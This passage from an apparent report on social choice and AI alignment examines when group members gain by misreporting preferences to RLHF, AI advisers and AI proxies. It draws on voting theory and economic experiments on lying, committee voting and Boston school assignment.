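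The misreport also works with comparisons. An A supporter who is shown B and C can falsely say that C is better. With that one false answer, B wins only six comparisons, the same number as A, and the tie-break again picks A.

The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model that can give any option any score. A real reward model has to generalise from limited data to answers that nobody has compared, so the match is approximate. Even so, the developer has unintentionally adopted something close to a voting rule that is especially open to misreports.

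### Exaggerating the strength of a preference

Comparisons record which option a person prefers but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, although the information matters far more to the minority who need it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the group's average valuation from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

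A group might therefore want the AI to learn how strongly members feel, but this rewards exaggeration. The Bradley–Terry model already estimates strength of preference indirectly. It assumes that someone with a mild preference picks the option they like better perhaps 60% of the time, and it treats more consistent answers as a sign of a stronger preference. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that under this model a person always gains by exaggerating how much they care, and gains more the further they exaggerate.

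It's not obvious that this is lying. A careful person who always picks the answer they slightly prefer gets more weight than someone who answers on impulse, without giving any false answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that standard RLHF becomes strategyproof when everybody answers this decisively, so that answers show only which side each person takes, and the model then chooses at random in matching proportions. For example, an option preferred by three members in five comes up 60% of the time. A false answer then only makes the AI more likely to do what the member likes less.

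This result assumes that people's valuations are linear in a fixed set of features and that the AI will face the same mix of two-way choices as in training. It amounts to voting issue by issue. It would not protect the board if the AI looked for the single plan with the highest score, because one false answer about B and C could still change the winner.

### What one strategic labeler can do

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied how much damage labelers, the people who supply comparisons, can do by answering strategically. In their model, each of k labelers answers questions about a fixed set of examples and may answer as if they had different values. They examined two recent RLHF methods designed for people who disagree, one that maximises the labelers' total welfare and one that protects the worst-off labeler,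 and found that neither is strategyproof.

Their example for the first method has two labelers and two actions. Action a gives half a unit of something only labeler 1 values and half a unit of something only labeler 2 values. Action b gives only three-quarters of a unit of what labeler 1 values. If both labelers answer honestly, the AI picks action a, which is worth 1 in total. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike what labeler 2 values, action a appears to be worth only 1/2, so the AI picks action b, which is worth 3/4. Labeler 1 gains a quarter of a unit and labeler 2 loses half a unit.

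With more labelers, the worst case is much worse. Suppose k − 1 of the k labelers moderately prefer one action. The other action offers a little of what the remaining labeler wants and a lot of a feature nobody cares about. If that labeler claims to care intensely about the irrelevant feature, the claim outweighs everyone else's honest answers, and total welfare drops from nearly the maximum possible to nearly zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues constructed this case to show how bad the outcome can get, so it doesn't show what usually happens.

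### What a strategyproof method can cost

They also prove that any strategyproof RLHF method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare, even with unlimited data. The proof turns a vote into a learning problem. Each option on the ballot becomes an action with its own feature, and each voter becomes a labeler who values their favourite at 1, their second choice at just under 1 and everything else at almost nothing. The action the learning method picks wins the vote. If no labeler can gain by misreporting, no voter can either, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem the method must either always pick one labeler's favourite or choose from only two actions.

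Suppose the method obeys one member of a board of five. That member ranks X first and Y second, and the other four rank Y first and X last. It picks X, which is worth about 1 in total, although Y is worth almost 5. A method confined to two actions can do even worse, because everybody may consider both nearly worthless. Obeying a randomly drawn member also yields only about 1 out of a possible 5 if each member has a different favourite but all share a second choice.

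### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this limit by adding an assumption about what the AI can do. Their method first estimates, for each labeler separately, how much weight they put on each feature, with a margin of error. It then takes the median weight for each feature across labelers and picks the behaviour with the best guaranteed value, given the margins of error.

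Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration. Suppose five labelers give a feature weights of −1, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The median is 1, so the AI provides as much of the feature as it can. If a labeler who dislikes the feature reports −100 instead of −1, the average falls from 0.8 to −19, but the median stays at 1. This labeler can move the median only by reporting a weight above 1, which cannot help them.

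This method requires each labeler's values to be linear in known features. It also adds the assumption that the AI can set each feature independently of the others. That assumption fails in the cases used to prove the 1/k limit, where the AI can pick only one action. It also fails for a spending plan with a fixed total, because more money for one item means less for another. The guarantee would therefore not hold for the charity's board.

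Even when its assumptions hold, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because an estimation error can push a median across zero and give someone a reason to misreport. The bound on what a labeler can gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. The bound also depends on how well those comparisons cover everything the AI might do. Welfare approaches the best achievable only if the number of labelers also grows. On a board of five, the median can remain far from the average no matter how many questions the members answer.

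Other methods also give only partial protection. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) caps the incentive to manipulate at a level that depends on a group's true share of the population. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) rewards truthful workers with more influence or payment over repeated rounds. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe an earlier scheme of this type, by Hao and Duan, that gives more weight to the most accurate labelers. When board members disagree about what they want, there is no correct answer against which to measure accuracy.

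### Who chooses the questions

On a ballot, every member ranks the same options. When an AI learns from comparisons, someone chooses which options each member compares, and that person can change the result even if every member answers honestly. Suppose the five board members compare A with B and A with C, but not B with C. A wins six of its ten comparisons, while B and C each win two of five. A gets the highest score, but B would have won if the members had also compared B with C.

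In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) tested a subtler version on recorded judgments of whether a chatbot's replies were safe. Each of 104 people judged three replies, and each reply had three judges. The organiser used people's past judgments to predict who would call which reply unsafe, then used those predictions to assign the judges, without changing anyone's workload or the gender balance of each panel. In one split of the data, the trained model flagged 72% of new replies as unsafe, compared with 16% when the assignment ignored past judgments. The effect was much smaller in another split, where the figures were 5% and 0%.

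Liu and colleagues used ratings of hazards in road videos and could push the model's scores up or down by about 3.5 points on a 100-point scale. Fixing some of the assignments in advance, by a rule that ignored judgments, narrowed the gap between the raised and lowered scores. A small board can avoid the problem more simply by having every member answer every question.

### Learning from behaviour outside the vote

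An AI could also infer preferences from things members do for other reasons, such as the documents they open, the messages they write or the way they spend their own budgets. If members did these things before they knew the AI would use the records, they had no reason to fake them, so the group avoids the problem, though probably only once. When members know that the AI uses these records, their everyday behaviour becomes a move in a game form, and Gibbard's theorem applies to it too.

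*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), which reports an online lab experiment, concludes that users adapt their behaviour to shape the content a recommendation algorithm will show them later. A strategic user may, for instance, skip a video they would like to watch because they don't want to be shown more like it. Each user in the experiment was trying to influence only their own recommendations. Board members also compete with one another, so their incentive to act strategically may be stronger.

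Behaviour that takes little effort or money is the easiest to fake. A board member who wants plan A can open its documents every morning, praise it in messages and ask the AI worried questions about plan B. Spending their own department's money on preparations for plan A would be harder to fake, for the same reason that a high β encourages honest demonstrations, but members with larger budgets could afford more of it. A ballot at least limits each member to one ranking, whereas members can send as many messages as they like.

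The group could tell the AI to use only records that members can no longer influence. Nobody could then gain by faking anything, but a member who changed their mind about plan A would have no way to tell the AI.

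## Estimating whether high stakes and automatic execution make members misreport

A member who could gain by misreporting may still report honestly. That could change when the vote directs an AI, because the result may matter a great deal to the member and, under automatic execution, nobody will set it aside. Economists have studied these two influences separately, in surveys, dice games and small committees. A simple model helps work out what their findings imply for a board.

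### A model of the decision

Consider a member who is thinking about one particular misreport. The expected net gain from it is

e·s·(qG − rL) − k

Here e is the chance that the result takes effect, and s is the size of the stakes. The misreport improves the result with probability q, for a gain of G, and makes it worse with probability r, for a loss of L. The last term, k, is the burden of misreporting that the member bears whatever happens. It includes the discomfort of lying and the effort of working out which ballot to cast. It can also include direct harm, such as what a member suffers by neglecting their work in order to fake a demonstration.

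For an A supporter on the five-member board, let s be the amount, in euros, they would pay to get A instead of B, so G is 1. Getting C instead of B would be a loss twice that size, so L is 2. Demoting B has a 10% chance of electing A and a 2% chance of electing C, so the term in brackets is 0.10 × 1 − 0.02 × 2 = 0.06. If k is €3, misreporting is worthwhile when e × s is more than €50.

| Chance that the result takes effect | Stakes above which the misreport pays |
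|---|---|
| 50% | €100 |
| 90% | €56 |
| 100% | €50 |

A member with €75 at stake would vote honestly if the board followed only half of its votes, because the expected gain from misreporting, €2.25, would not cover the €3 cost. If the AI carried out every result, the expected gain would be €4.50 and the member would misreport. Members with less than €50 or more than €100 at stake would cast the same ballot either way. If the board already follows nine votes in ten, automatic execution lowers the stake above which members misreport only from €56 to €50.

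If k is zero, neither e nor s affects which ballot is best. Both multiply the possible gain and the possible loss equally, so they can make a worthwhile misreport more valuable but cannot make a bad one worthwhile. Chen and Schonger (2013), in *Social Preferences or Sacred Values?*, use a similar fact to study moral motives. Someone who cares only about consequences, or who acts purely from duty, makes the same choice however likely it is to count. According to Chen and Schonger, that likelihood changes the choices only of people who mix the two motives. In the formula, leaving effort aside, a person who cares only about consequences has a k of zero, and a person who acts purely from duty has a k larger than any possible gain.

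The values of q and r depend heavily on what the member knows. Suppose the A supporter knows nothing about the other four ballots and considers all 1,296 combinations equally likely. Swapping B and C changes the winner from B to A in 98 combinations, but it makes C win in 168 where A or B would otherwise have won. The swap therefore loses on average, however the member values the three options, and higher stakes increase the loss. A member who knows the other ballots can swap only when it works, which makes r zero.

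### Caution, irreversible results and human implementers

In the formula, a chance of losing €1,000 cancels an equal chance of winning €1,000, but many people are more cautious with large sums. Suppose a member values the charity's reserves on a logarithmic scale, so that halving them is as bad as doubling them is good. A successful misreport adds s to the reserves and one that backfires removes 2s, with the same chances as before. Even if k is zero, raising s makes the misreport more attractive only until s reaches a quarter of the reserves, and the member does better to vote honestly once s exceeds about 41% of them.

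For a cautious member, higher stakes and more certain execution therefore have different effects. Raising s can lead the member to report honestly, but raising e still makes no difference when k is zero, because it raises the chances of success and backfiring in the same proportion.

Irreversible results have a similar effect if they make losses worse. A board that can undo a disaster next month limits the loss L, so a member may risk a misreport. If the AI spends the money at once, L might rise from 2 to 5. The expected loss, 0.02 × 5, then equals the expected gain, so the member gains nothing on average by misreporting. But irreversibility can also raise the gain G, because the losing side can no longer overturn a narrow win. The overall effect depends on whether the board would have been more likely to reverse a disaster or a narrow win. Boards are probably more willing to undo disasters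 than results that a minority merely dislikes, so irreversibility should usually discourage misreports.

A human who carries out the result can protect members in the same way. Suppose the charity's director follows 80% of the board's votes and, if C wins, softens the plan so that L is only 0.5. The expected gain per euro at stake is then 0.8 × (0.10 − 0.02 × 0.5), or 0.072, and misreporting is worthwhile when the stake is above about €42. If an AI automatically carries out every result without softening it, the threshold rises to €50. Replacing the director with the AI would therefore make this member less likely to misreport, even though the result would be certain to take effect. A delay or veto before the AI acts would restore some of the director's protection.

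### Experiments on whether votes count

Economists who use surveys to value public goods have long asked whether people answer differently when their answers count. They call a survey consequential if respondents care about the outcome and believe that their answers could influence it. In *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits*, Carson, Groves and colleagues (2004) tested the effect of consequentiality at a sports-card show in Tucson, Arizona. The paper is a draft of *Consequentiality* (Carson, Groves and List, 2014).

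Each group of visitors voted on whether everyone in the room should pay $10 and receive a ticket stub from a record-breaking baseball game. The proposal passed if more than half voted yes. In some groups, the result was binding. In others, the organisers rolled a ten-sided die to decide whether it was binding, with odds they had announced beforehand. One set of voters knew their vote was purely hypothetical.

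| Chance that a yes majority is binding | Voters | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96 | 45.8% |
| 80% | 46 | 41.3% |
| 50% | 52 | 48.1% |
| 20% | 50 | 44.0% |
| 0% | 58 | 60.3% |

The first four rows differ by no more than chance would explain. Only the hypothetical vote has a yes share that is higher by a statistically significant margin.

The formula gives the same prediction. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, so q is zero and a member gains nothing by misreporting at any value of e or s. One would expect these results if people vote honestly whenever honesty is their best strategy and the vote has some chance of counting. The results can't be generalized to a vote among three options, where q can be positive and more certain execution could lead a member to misreport.

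Carson and colleagues also ran a version in which honesty was not the best strategy. If a yes majority turned out not to be binding, everyone received the stub free. Somebody who valued the stub at $5 would not want to pay $10 for it, but with a 20% chance of having to pay, a yes majority would get them the stub for an expected $2. At those odds, 71.4% of 49 people voted yes, compared with 44.0% when there was no free stub. With an 80% chance of having to pay, the expected price was $8, and 58.2% of 55 people voted yes, compared with 41.3% when there was no free stub.

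Arguably, a yes vote was an honest response to this more generous offer. Even so, many people noticed the incentive and acted on it within a session of about half an hour. They responded more strongly when the vote was less likely to be binding, because a yes majority could still get them a free stub. A board creates a similar incentive if its director sets some results aside but still studies the ballots for guidance. Automatic execution would remove that incentive, as long as the AI uses the ballots only to find the winner.

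Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, looked for strategic voting more directly. They asked 220 people in Quebec City to vote yes or no on 12 tree-planting projects, each of which would cost them personally C$10 to C$75. In three treatments, the votes could commit participants to pay for a real project. For two of these, the researchers announced rules under which more yes votes made a project more likely to go ahead. For the third, they kept the rule secret until everyone had voted. In a fourth treatment, nobody paid anything. All participants knew that a government agency would receive the results.

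For a typical project, Vossler and colleagues estimated that people would pay C$45 on average in the binding treatment with the clearest rule. The estimate from the non-binding treatment was C$60, or 32% more. Valuations did not differ significantly among the three binding treatments. Valuations from the non-binding treatment matched these only among participants who believed their answers had more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

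After voting, participants reported whether they had considered how others might vote, which Vossler and colleagues treated as a sign of strategic voting. Under the two announced rules, 7 of 58 and 7 of 55 participants said this had affected at least one of their votes, compared with 13 of 52 under the secret rule and 1 of 55 when the vote was non-binding. This suggests that people think more about each other's votes when the result will take effect. However, people may also consider others' votes because they care what others want. Excluding the participants who said their votes were affected did not change the main results. Each decision, like the baseball vote, was between two options, so participants had little to gain from considering how others might vote.

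### Protest votes and careful reading

More certain execution can also make ballots more honest. Some members may rank an option high as a protest because they expect that nobody will carry it out. Suppose the protest is worth €4 to a member, and the discomfort and effort of casting a false ballot are equivalent to losing €3. The false ballot can't improve the result, and if the result is carried out, the ballot's expected harm is €0.04 for each euro at stake. The member then gains from protesting only while e × s, the probability of execution times the stakes, is below €25. With €30 at stake, the member protests if the board follows half of its votes, but votes honestly if the AI carries out every result.

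A group that switches to automatic execution may therefore lose some protest votes and gain some strategic ones. The two survey experiments did not measure protest voting, but they show that people express more support when a vote has no direct consequences. This suggests that a board should not rely on a hypothetical poll to predict its binding vote.

Members may also read the plans more carefully if they know that one of them will take effect. The evidence for this is mixed. Carson and colleagues found that answers were more erratic in the hypothetical vote, even after allowing for differences between voters. But answers were no more erratic when the vote had a 20% chance of being binding than when it was certain to be. This suggests that members answer more carefully when a vote might count, but that raising the chance above 20% makes little difference.

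In Quebec, the clarity of the rule seems to have mattered more than whether it was binding. The unexplained variation in what people would pay had a standard deviation of C$22 under the most transparent binding rule, C$37 and C$33 under the other two binding rules, and C$33 in the non-binding treatment. If members cannot tell how an AI will turn their ballots into a decision, making the decision binding may do little to improve the ballots.

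### How much people lie when the stakes rise

In the standard experiment on lying, people roll a die in private and report the number, earning more money for reporting a higher one. Researchers cannot prove that an individual lied, but they can compare the group's reports with the results expected from fair dice. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this type.

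The studies covered 44,390 people in 47 countries. On a scale from 0 (the group earned what honest reports would have paid) to 1 (everyone claimed the top payment), the average was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In experiments with many rounds, fewer than one participant in 20 always claimed the higher payment. When Abeler, Becker and Falk phoned a representative sample of Germans at home, reports were even more honest, coming close to the truthful distribution despite a strong incentive to lie.

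Abeler and colleagues report that higher stakes barely changed the average score. The most a participant could gain ranged from a few cents to $50, and each extra dollar changed the score by −0.005 in comparisons between studies and by +0.003 within studies.

This finding casts doubt on the model's assumption that k is a fixed sum for each person. In the dice experiment a lie always works and never backfires, so the net gain is s − k. If k were fixed but varied from person to person, raising s from a few cents to $50 should persuade many more people to lie. It did not, so k may grow with the stakes. Suppose k is 4.5% of s for the A supporter on the board. Then the stakes don't affect whether the supporter misreports, but execution still does. Misreporting is worth only 3% of s if the board follows half of its votes, but 6%, enough to exceed k, if the AI carries out every result. Another explanation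 is that some people lie for almost nothing and others won't lie for any amount. In that case neither e nor s would change many ballots.

In *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior*, Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2021) found that very high payments can reduce lying. Over 20 rounds, their 560 participants in Rennes opened numbered boxes on a screen and reported the first number they saw, while the software recorded the true number. Among participants who learned nothing about other people's behaviour, 32.5% of reports were lies when payments ranged from €0.10 to €0.60, 31.6% when payments were ten times as high, and 20% when they were forty times as high. Le Maux and colleagues suggest that people may be more averse to lying when the payment is higher, but they could not rule out other explanations, such as a greater fear of being seen as a liar or gratitude to the experimenter.

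Members are probably less honest in a vote than people are in a dice game. Abeler and colleagues concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. In a new experiment, people lied less when the researchers could see the true result. Nobody can see a member's true ranking, and a secret ballot hides even a suspicious-looking submitted ranking, so concern for reputation should restrain voters less. Many people also consider tactical voting legitimate, so they may feel little discomfort about it.

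A false ballot also affects other people, whereas a false dice report usually costs only the experimenter money. Le Maux and colleagues note that lying does tend to rise with the payoff in experiments where one person deceives another. They also cite an experiment by Kajackaite and Gneezy in which lying increased with the payoff when participants didn't have to worry about being found out. In *High stakes*, Rahwan, Hauser and colleagues (2018) also reported a little more cheating when the stakes were high.

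Repetition could weaken honesty on a board that votes every month. In Rennes, the share of lies rose over the 20 rounds under most conditions. People who had underestimated how much others lied also lied more when they learned the true figure. Lies made up 28% of their reports, compared with 13% among similar people who did not learn it. But Abeler and colleagues found no increase in lying when people reported repeatedly.

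All of these stakes are tiny compared with the money in a charity's accounts. A member directing an AI may be deciding about thousands or millions of euros, though most of that money belongs to the organisation. The dice experiments give some reason to doubt that misreports rise in step with the stakes, but they provide little evidence about sums that large.

### Borda votes in three-member committees

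Committee experiments come closer to a board's situation because they offer more than two options and a misreport can backfire. In *(When and How) Do Voters Try to Manipulate?*, Kube and Puppe had 144 people vote in committees of three, using a version of the Borda rule with four options. Each participant's payment depended on which option won, so the researchers knew everyone's true ranking. One member of each committee learned the other two members' preferences.

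If everyone voted honestly, this informed member would get their second choice, but the right misreport would get them their first choice, worth €1.50 more. When informed members knew the others' preferences but not their votes, 11% cast such a ballot in one version of the payments and 17% in another. When they also knew the votes, they did so in 50% and 52% of the cases where a profitable misreport existed.

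These rates are low, but many of the other members also misreported their rankings. Among informed members who did not know the votes, 47% cast a different kind of false ballot, ranking their second choice first to secure it. Only 28% in one version and 19% in the other submitted their true rankings. These false ballots would usually have left the winner unchanged, but they would mislead an AI that consulted the rankings to settle open details.

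The informed member had good reason to be cautious about how the others would vote. A failed attempt to win their first choice could leave them with their third, worth €1.80 less than their second. Members who knew only their own preferences voted honestly about three-quarters of the time. If two such members decide independently, both will be honest in only about 56% of votes, so the informed member could not reliably predict their ballots from their preferences.

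Once members knew the votes, a misreport carried no risk, so the formula reduces to a gain of €1.50 minus k. About half of the members who had this opportunity didn't take it. Either k was more than €1.50 for them or they did not find the right ballot. Kube and Puppe consider the 50% rate an upper bound on manipulation in practice, because real votes are more complicated. That may be true of votes with similarly small stakes, but a board member with far more than €1.50 to gain has more reason to put in the effort and would have more time than the hour-long session allowed.

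### How parents gamed Boston's school assignment

Outside the laboratory, parents in Boston had both high stakes and a procedure that acted on their rankings. The school system served more than 60,000 students in almost 140 schools. Until the system changed its method, an algorithm gave each school's places first to children whose parents had ranked that school first, in order of priority. Children whose parents had ranked it second got in only if places were left. A family that missed out on a popular first choice could therefore find its second choice already full.

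Parents could avoid this by ranking a less popular school first, even if they preferred another. The West Zone Parents Group, whose members met regularly before admissions, advised parents in the minutes of an October 2003 meeting to find an undersubscribed school they liked and rank it first.

In *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) found evidence in the district's records that some parents ranked schools strategically, paying close attention to how many places each school had, while others apparently did not. They also showed that many children who received no place could have got into a school on their list if their parents had ranked the schools differently. In July 2005 the Boston School Committee voted to replace its assignment method with one under which parents do best by ranking schools honestly. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem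 does not rule out such a method, because the families' preferences are restricted, in that each family cares only about its own child's place.

The old method's effects on honest families are less clear than this history suggests. Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, proved that honest students in effect lose priority to strategic ones under the old method. But Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, showed that in large school systems where many students share the same priority, many honest and strategic students can prefer the old method, while many others of both kinds prefer the new one.

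The Boston case shows that ordinary people can learn to game an algorithm when the result matters to them, the procedure repeats every year and they can share advice. It does not isolate the effect of automatic execution, because there was no comparison group of parents whose rankings were only advisory. The incentive was also unusually strong, because a parent's ranking could decide their own child's school no matter how many other families took part. Boston is therefore a better guide to a board of five than to a large group.

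Other parents did not adapt even though their children's schooling was also at stake, so high stakes alone did not make everyone strategic. Some may have objected to misreporting, but the children left without a place suggest that many parents did not know which ranking would serve them best. For those families, the effort included in k was probably a bigger obstacle than the discomfort of lying.

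### Testing whether an AI makes a difference

These studies did not compare votes carried out by an AI with votes carried out by people, so applying them to AI is an inference. An AI could affect misreporting even if the chance of execution stayed the same. Members might feel less uncomfortable misleading a machine than misleading a colleague, which would lower k. They might also expect the AI to follow a bad result more literally than a person would, which would raise L.

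An experiment could separate these effects by varying who carries out the result and how likely it is to take effect. An AI would carry out the result for some groups and a human for others, and under each arrangement the result would take effect either always or half of the time. The vote would need at least three options. Payments would have to fix each person's preferences, as in Kube and Puppe's committees, so that the researchers could recognise a misreport. Each of the four conditions would need about 250 independent participants to detect a rise in misreports from 15% to 25% with 80% power at the 5% significance level.

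A single board can't run such a test on itself. It can count how often its past results took effect as written, and it can estimate q and r by trying every ballot against the preferences it expects. But it can only guess k, and the answer is very sensitive to k. If k is €30 instead of €3, the A supporter's threshold under automatic execution rises from €50 to €500.

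## Working out what AI advisers and AI proxies let members do

A member who wants to misreport their preferences can get help from the same kind of AI system that carries out the decision. An AI adviser tells the member which ballot to cast, while an AI proxy learns the member's preferences and casts the ballot itself. Both could make misreports more common, though they help with some parts of misreporting more than others.

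### A forecast, a calculation and the will

To misreport well, a member needs a forecast of the other ballots, a calculation of the best reply to them, and a willingness to cast a false ballot.

An AI can easily do the calculation, since with three options there are only six ballots to try. An AI that can write and run a short program can also handle an uncertain forecast. On the five-member board, the program can weight each of the 1,296 combinations of the other four members' ballots by its probability and pick the ballot with the best average result.

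Forecasting the other members' votes is harder. An adviser that has read the minutes, the members' messages and their past ballots may be able to guess how they will vote. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which language models accurately predicted people's votes on new policy statements from their earlier votes. But the chance of at least one error grows with the number of colleagues. An adviser that predicts each colleague's ballot correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four right in about 66% of votes. At 70% accuracy, the figure is 24%.

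A better forecast of when misreporting will work can matter more than saved effort. In the earlier model, misreporting under automatic execution was worthwhile for the A supporter only if more than €50 was at stake. If an adviser saves effort and so reduces k, the burden of misreporting, from €3 to €1, that threshold falls to about €17. If the adviser leaves k at €3 but finds an occasion when misreporting has a 60% chance of success and a 5% chance of backfiring, instead of 10% and 2%, the threshold falls to €6.

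AI may weaken what holds members back from voting strategically, though they must still want to do it. In Kube and Puppe's committees, about half of the members did not misreport their preferences even when doing so was sure to benefit them. An AI adviser would help those who had failed to find the right ballot. Those who disliked lying might still refuse, unless lying through an intermediary feels less like lying. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, notes that delegation can lead to more selfish behaviour and even cheating. It also describes experiments in which delegating to an artificial agent worked as a commitment and kept people from reacting emotionally to what others did. It is uncertain how far either finding applies to voting.

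### What small neural networks learned from partial information

In *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) measured how well a strategic voter can do without seeing the other ballots. They trained over 100,000 small neural networks of 26 sizes, each to vote on behalf of one member while everyone else voted honestly. Each election used one of eight voting rules, with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 options.

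Each network received the member's own valuations and one of six kinds of information about the group:

- the number of first places for each option
- the order of the options by first places, without the numbers
- the majority's preference between each pair of options, with its margin
- the same preferences without the margins
- the same preferences with the margins ranked by size
- the winner on honest ballots

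The network then chose a ranking to submit. Holliday and colleagues scored it by the average gain over an honest ballot, as a share of the difference in value between the member's best and worst options.

The Borda rule was easy to exploit, since knowing only which option the majority preferred in each pair was enough for a sizeable gain. With two of the three models of voters' preferences, large enough networks could use this information to gain under all eight rules, though the gain was small under some of them.

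Instant-runoff was hard to exploit with partial information, although a member who knew every ballot could gain considerably by voting strategically. The one exception was that a network given only the winner under honest voting achieved 30% to 40% of the gain available to a fully informed member.

Minimax and Split Cycle were the most resistant rules to strategic voting overall. Both compare the options in pairs and elect any option that beats every other. When there is none, Minimax elects the option whose worst defeat is smallest. Split Cycle ignores the narrowest majority in each cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. It then elects an option that none of the remaining majorities beats. When Holliday and colleagues placed voters and options at random in a two-dimensional space, even the best networks could not gain under either rule.

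On the five-member board, both rules elect A when everyone votes honestly, because three members prefer A to each rival. The A supporters have no reason to misreport, and the B supporters already rank A last, so they can't do anything more against it.

Minimax did far worse than instant-runoff in Green-Armytage's earlier estimates, but those allowed coalitions of any size. The rule that best resists an organised faction may not be the one that best resists a lone member with a good adviser.

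These results set a lower limit on what advisers can do. The networks were small, and the training method was not feasible beyond six options. An adviser that runs the exact calculation for a small board would do at least as well with the same information. Some of instant-runoff's resistance may therefore come from the networks' failure to make full use of the information they had, which a stronger adviser would overcome.

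### Testing language models as voters

The benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues shows a language model all the other ballots, so the model doesn't need to forecast them. Its 600 elections have five voters and three to five options, and they cover five voting rules. The model's voter can gain by misreporting its ranking in half of the elections, while honest voting is already its best choice in the other half. The model receives each election under four different prompts: an instruction to vote according to its true ranking, an instruction to get the best winner it can, a reminder that honest voting is important, and a role as an expert in voting theory.

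The paper gives baselines but no language-model results, and none appear to have come out since. A ballot chosen at random succeeds in 22% of the elections where a misreport can succeed. The figure is 30% for instant-runoff and 13% for the Borda rule, so a model that exploits 20% of its opportunities does worse than chance under instant-runoff and better than chance under Borda. A random voter also casts a false ballot in 93% of the elections where no misreport can help, while a skilled strategist would have no reason to.

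The planned test limits each answer to 256 tokens (fragments of words), which leaves little room to work through the count. A low score would therefore be weak evidence about an adviser that can reason at length or run a program. Comparing results across instructions may be more useful. If a model passes up gains when reminded about honesty but takes them under other instructions, the reminder has changed its willingness to misreport, since its ability is the same.

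### When a proxy votes for its member

Fulay and colleagues propose AI proxies for people who own shares through mutual funds. Few of these investors take part in company votes. When the fund manager Vanguard let some of them choose a voting policy for their shares, only 2% of those eligible did so. A proxy would learn an investor's views from questions and interviews, then estimate how likely the investor is to support each proposal. The fund would add up these estimates, weighted by how much each investor has invested.

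Investors may gain by exaggerating even though each proposal is a choice between yes and no. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether to round each estimate to a yes or a no before adding them up. Without rounding, an investor with a 60% chance of supporting a proposal counts as 0.6 of a vote, and can get a full vote by sounding certain. Rounding removes this reason to exaggerate.

If the proxies work in a fixed way, they and the voting rule together act as a single voting rule, with members' reports to their proxies serving as ballots. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to this combined rule when there are three or more options. So unless the combined rule is dictatorial or leaves only two possible winners, some member can sometimes gain by lying to their own proxy, even if every proxy tries to cast the best ballot for its member.

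Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo vote by plurality, with ties going to the earlier letter. Ana ranks the options A, B, C; Ben ranks them B, C, A; and Cleo ranks them C, B, A. Their proxies start with honest votes. Cleo's proxy, then Ben's, then Ana's may each change its vote if this gets its member a better result. They repeat the round until no proxy can improve its member's result by changing its vote.

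If all three members are honest with their proxies, each option starts with one vote and A wins the tie. A is Cleo's last choice, so Cleo's proxy switches to B, and B wins by two votes to one. No proxy can then get its member a better result by switching.

Now suppose Cleo tells her proxy that her ranking is C, A, B. A is winning, and the proxy has been told that Cleo prefers A to B, so it stays with C. A is Ben's last choice, so his proxy switches to C, which wins. Cleo gets her favourite because her lie kept her proxy from switching, which led Ben's to switch instead. If Ben also lies, claiming to rank the options B, A, C, neither proxy switches and A wins.

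*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) studies simpler proxies, each of which acts only on its own member's report. It compares the result the member gets by reporting honestly with the best result the proxy could have produced from any report. The gap is the most the member can gain by lying, so honesty is best exactly when the gap is zero.

Suppose a proxy casts whatever ranking the member describes. An A supporter on the five-member board who describes their ranking honestly gets B, but can get A by claiming to rank the options A, C, B. The gap is how much more that member values A than B. A proxy that always casts the same ballot is useless, but its gap is zero because nothing the member says changes the ballot.

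### The revelation principle and its limits

Building everyone's best strategy into the procedure might make lying pointless. This is the idea behind the revelation principle, a basic result in the theory of designing rules for strategic people. It concerns equilibria, which are sets of strategies where nobody can gain by changing only their own. For any procedure with an equilibrium, there is another procedure that asks people for their preferences, produces the same results and makes honesty an equilibrium.

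The proof, as Conitzer (2006), in *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation*, presents it, builds the new procedure from the old one. Let sᵢ(θᵢ) be the move that member i makes in the equilibrium when their preferences are θᵢ, and let o be the function that turns everyone's moves into a result. The new procedure asks for the preferences and returns

o(s₁(θ₁), …, sₙ(θₙ))

An AI proxy makes each member's move for them, like the clerk in the earlier argument about Gibbard's theorem. If lying to the proxy led to a better move, the member could have made that move under the old procedure, so the old strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

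The principle has a strong and a weak version. The strong version makes honesty best whatever the others do, but it applies only if the original procedure already gives every member a dominant strategy. By Gibbard's theorem, no acceptable procedure of that kind exists for a board with three or more options. The weak version makes honesty best only on average, given what a member believes about the others and assuming that they are honest. Conitzer and Walsh point out that a member may still do better by lying in a particular case. An adviser that can forecast the other members' reports helps its member recognise those cases.

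A procedure can also have several equilibria. If all five board members rank C first, no single member can change the result, so this is an equilibrium, even though everyone prefers B to C. Someone has to decide which equilibrium to build into the new procedure. Whitmeyer (2026) proves in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* that the revelation principle holds in all settings only if the designer assumes people will play the designer's favourite equilibrium.

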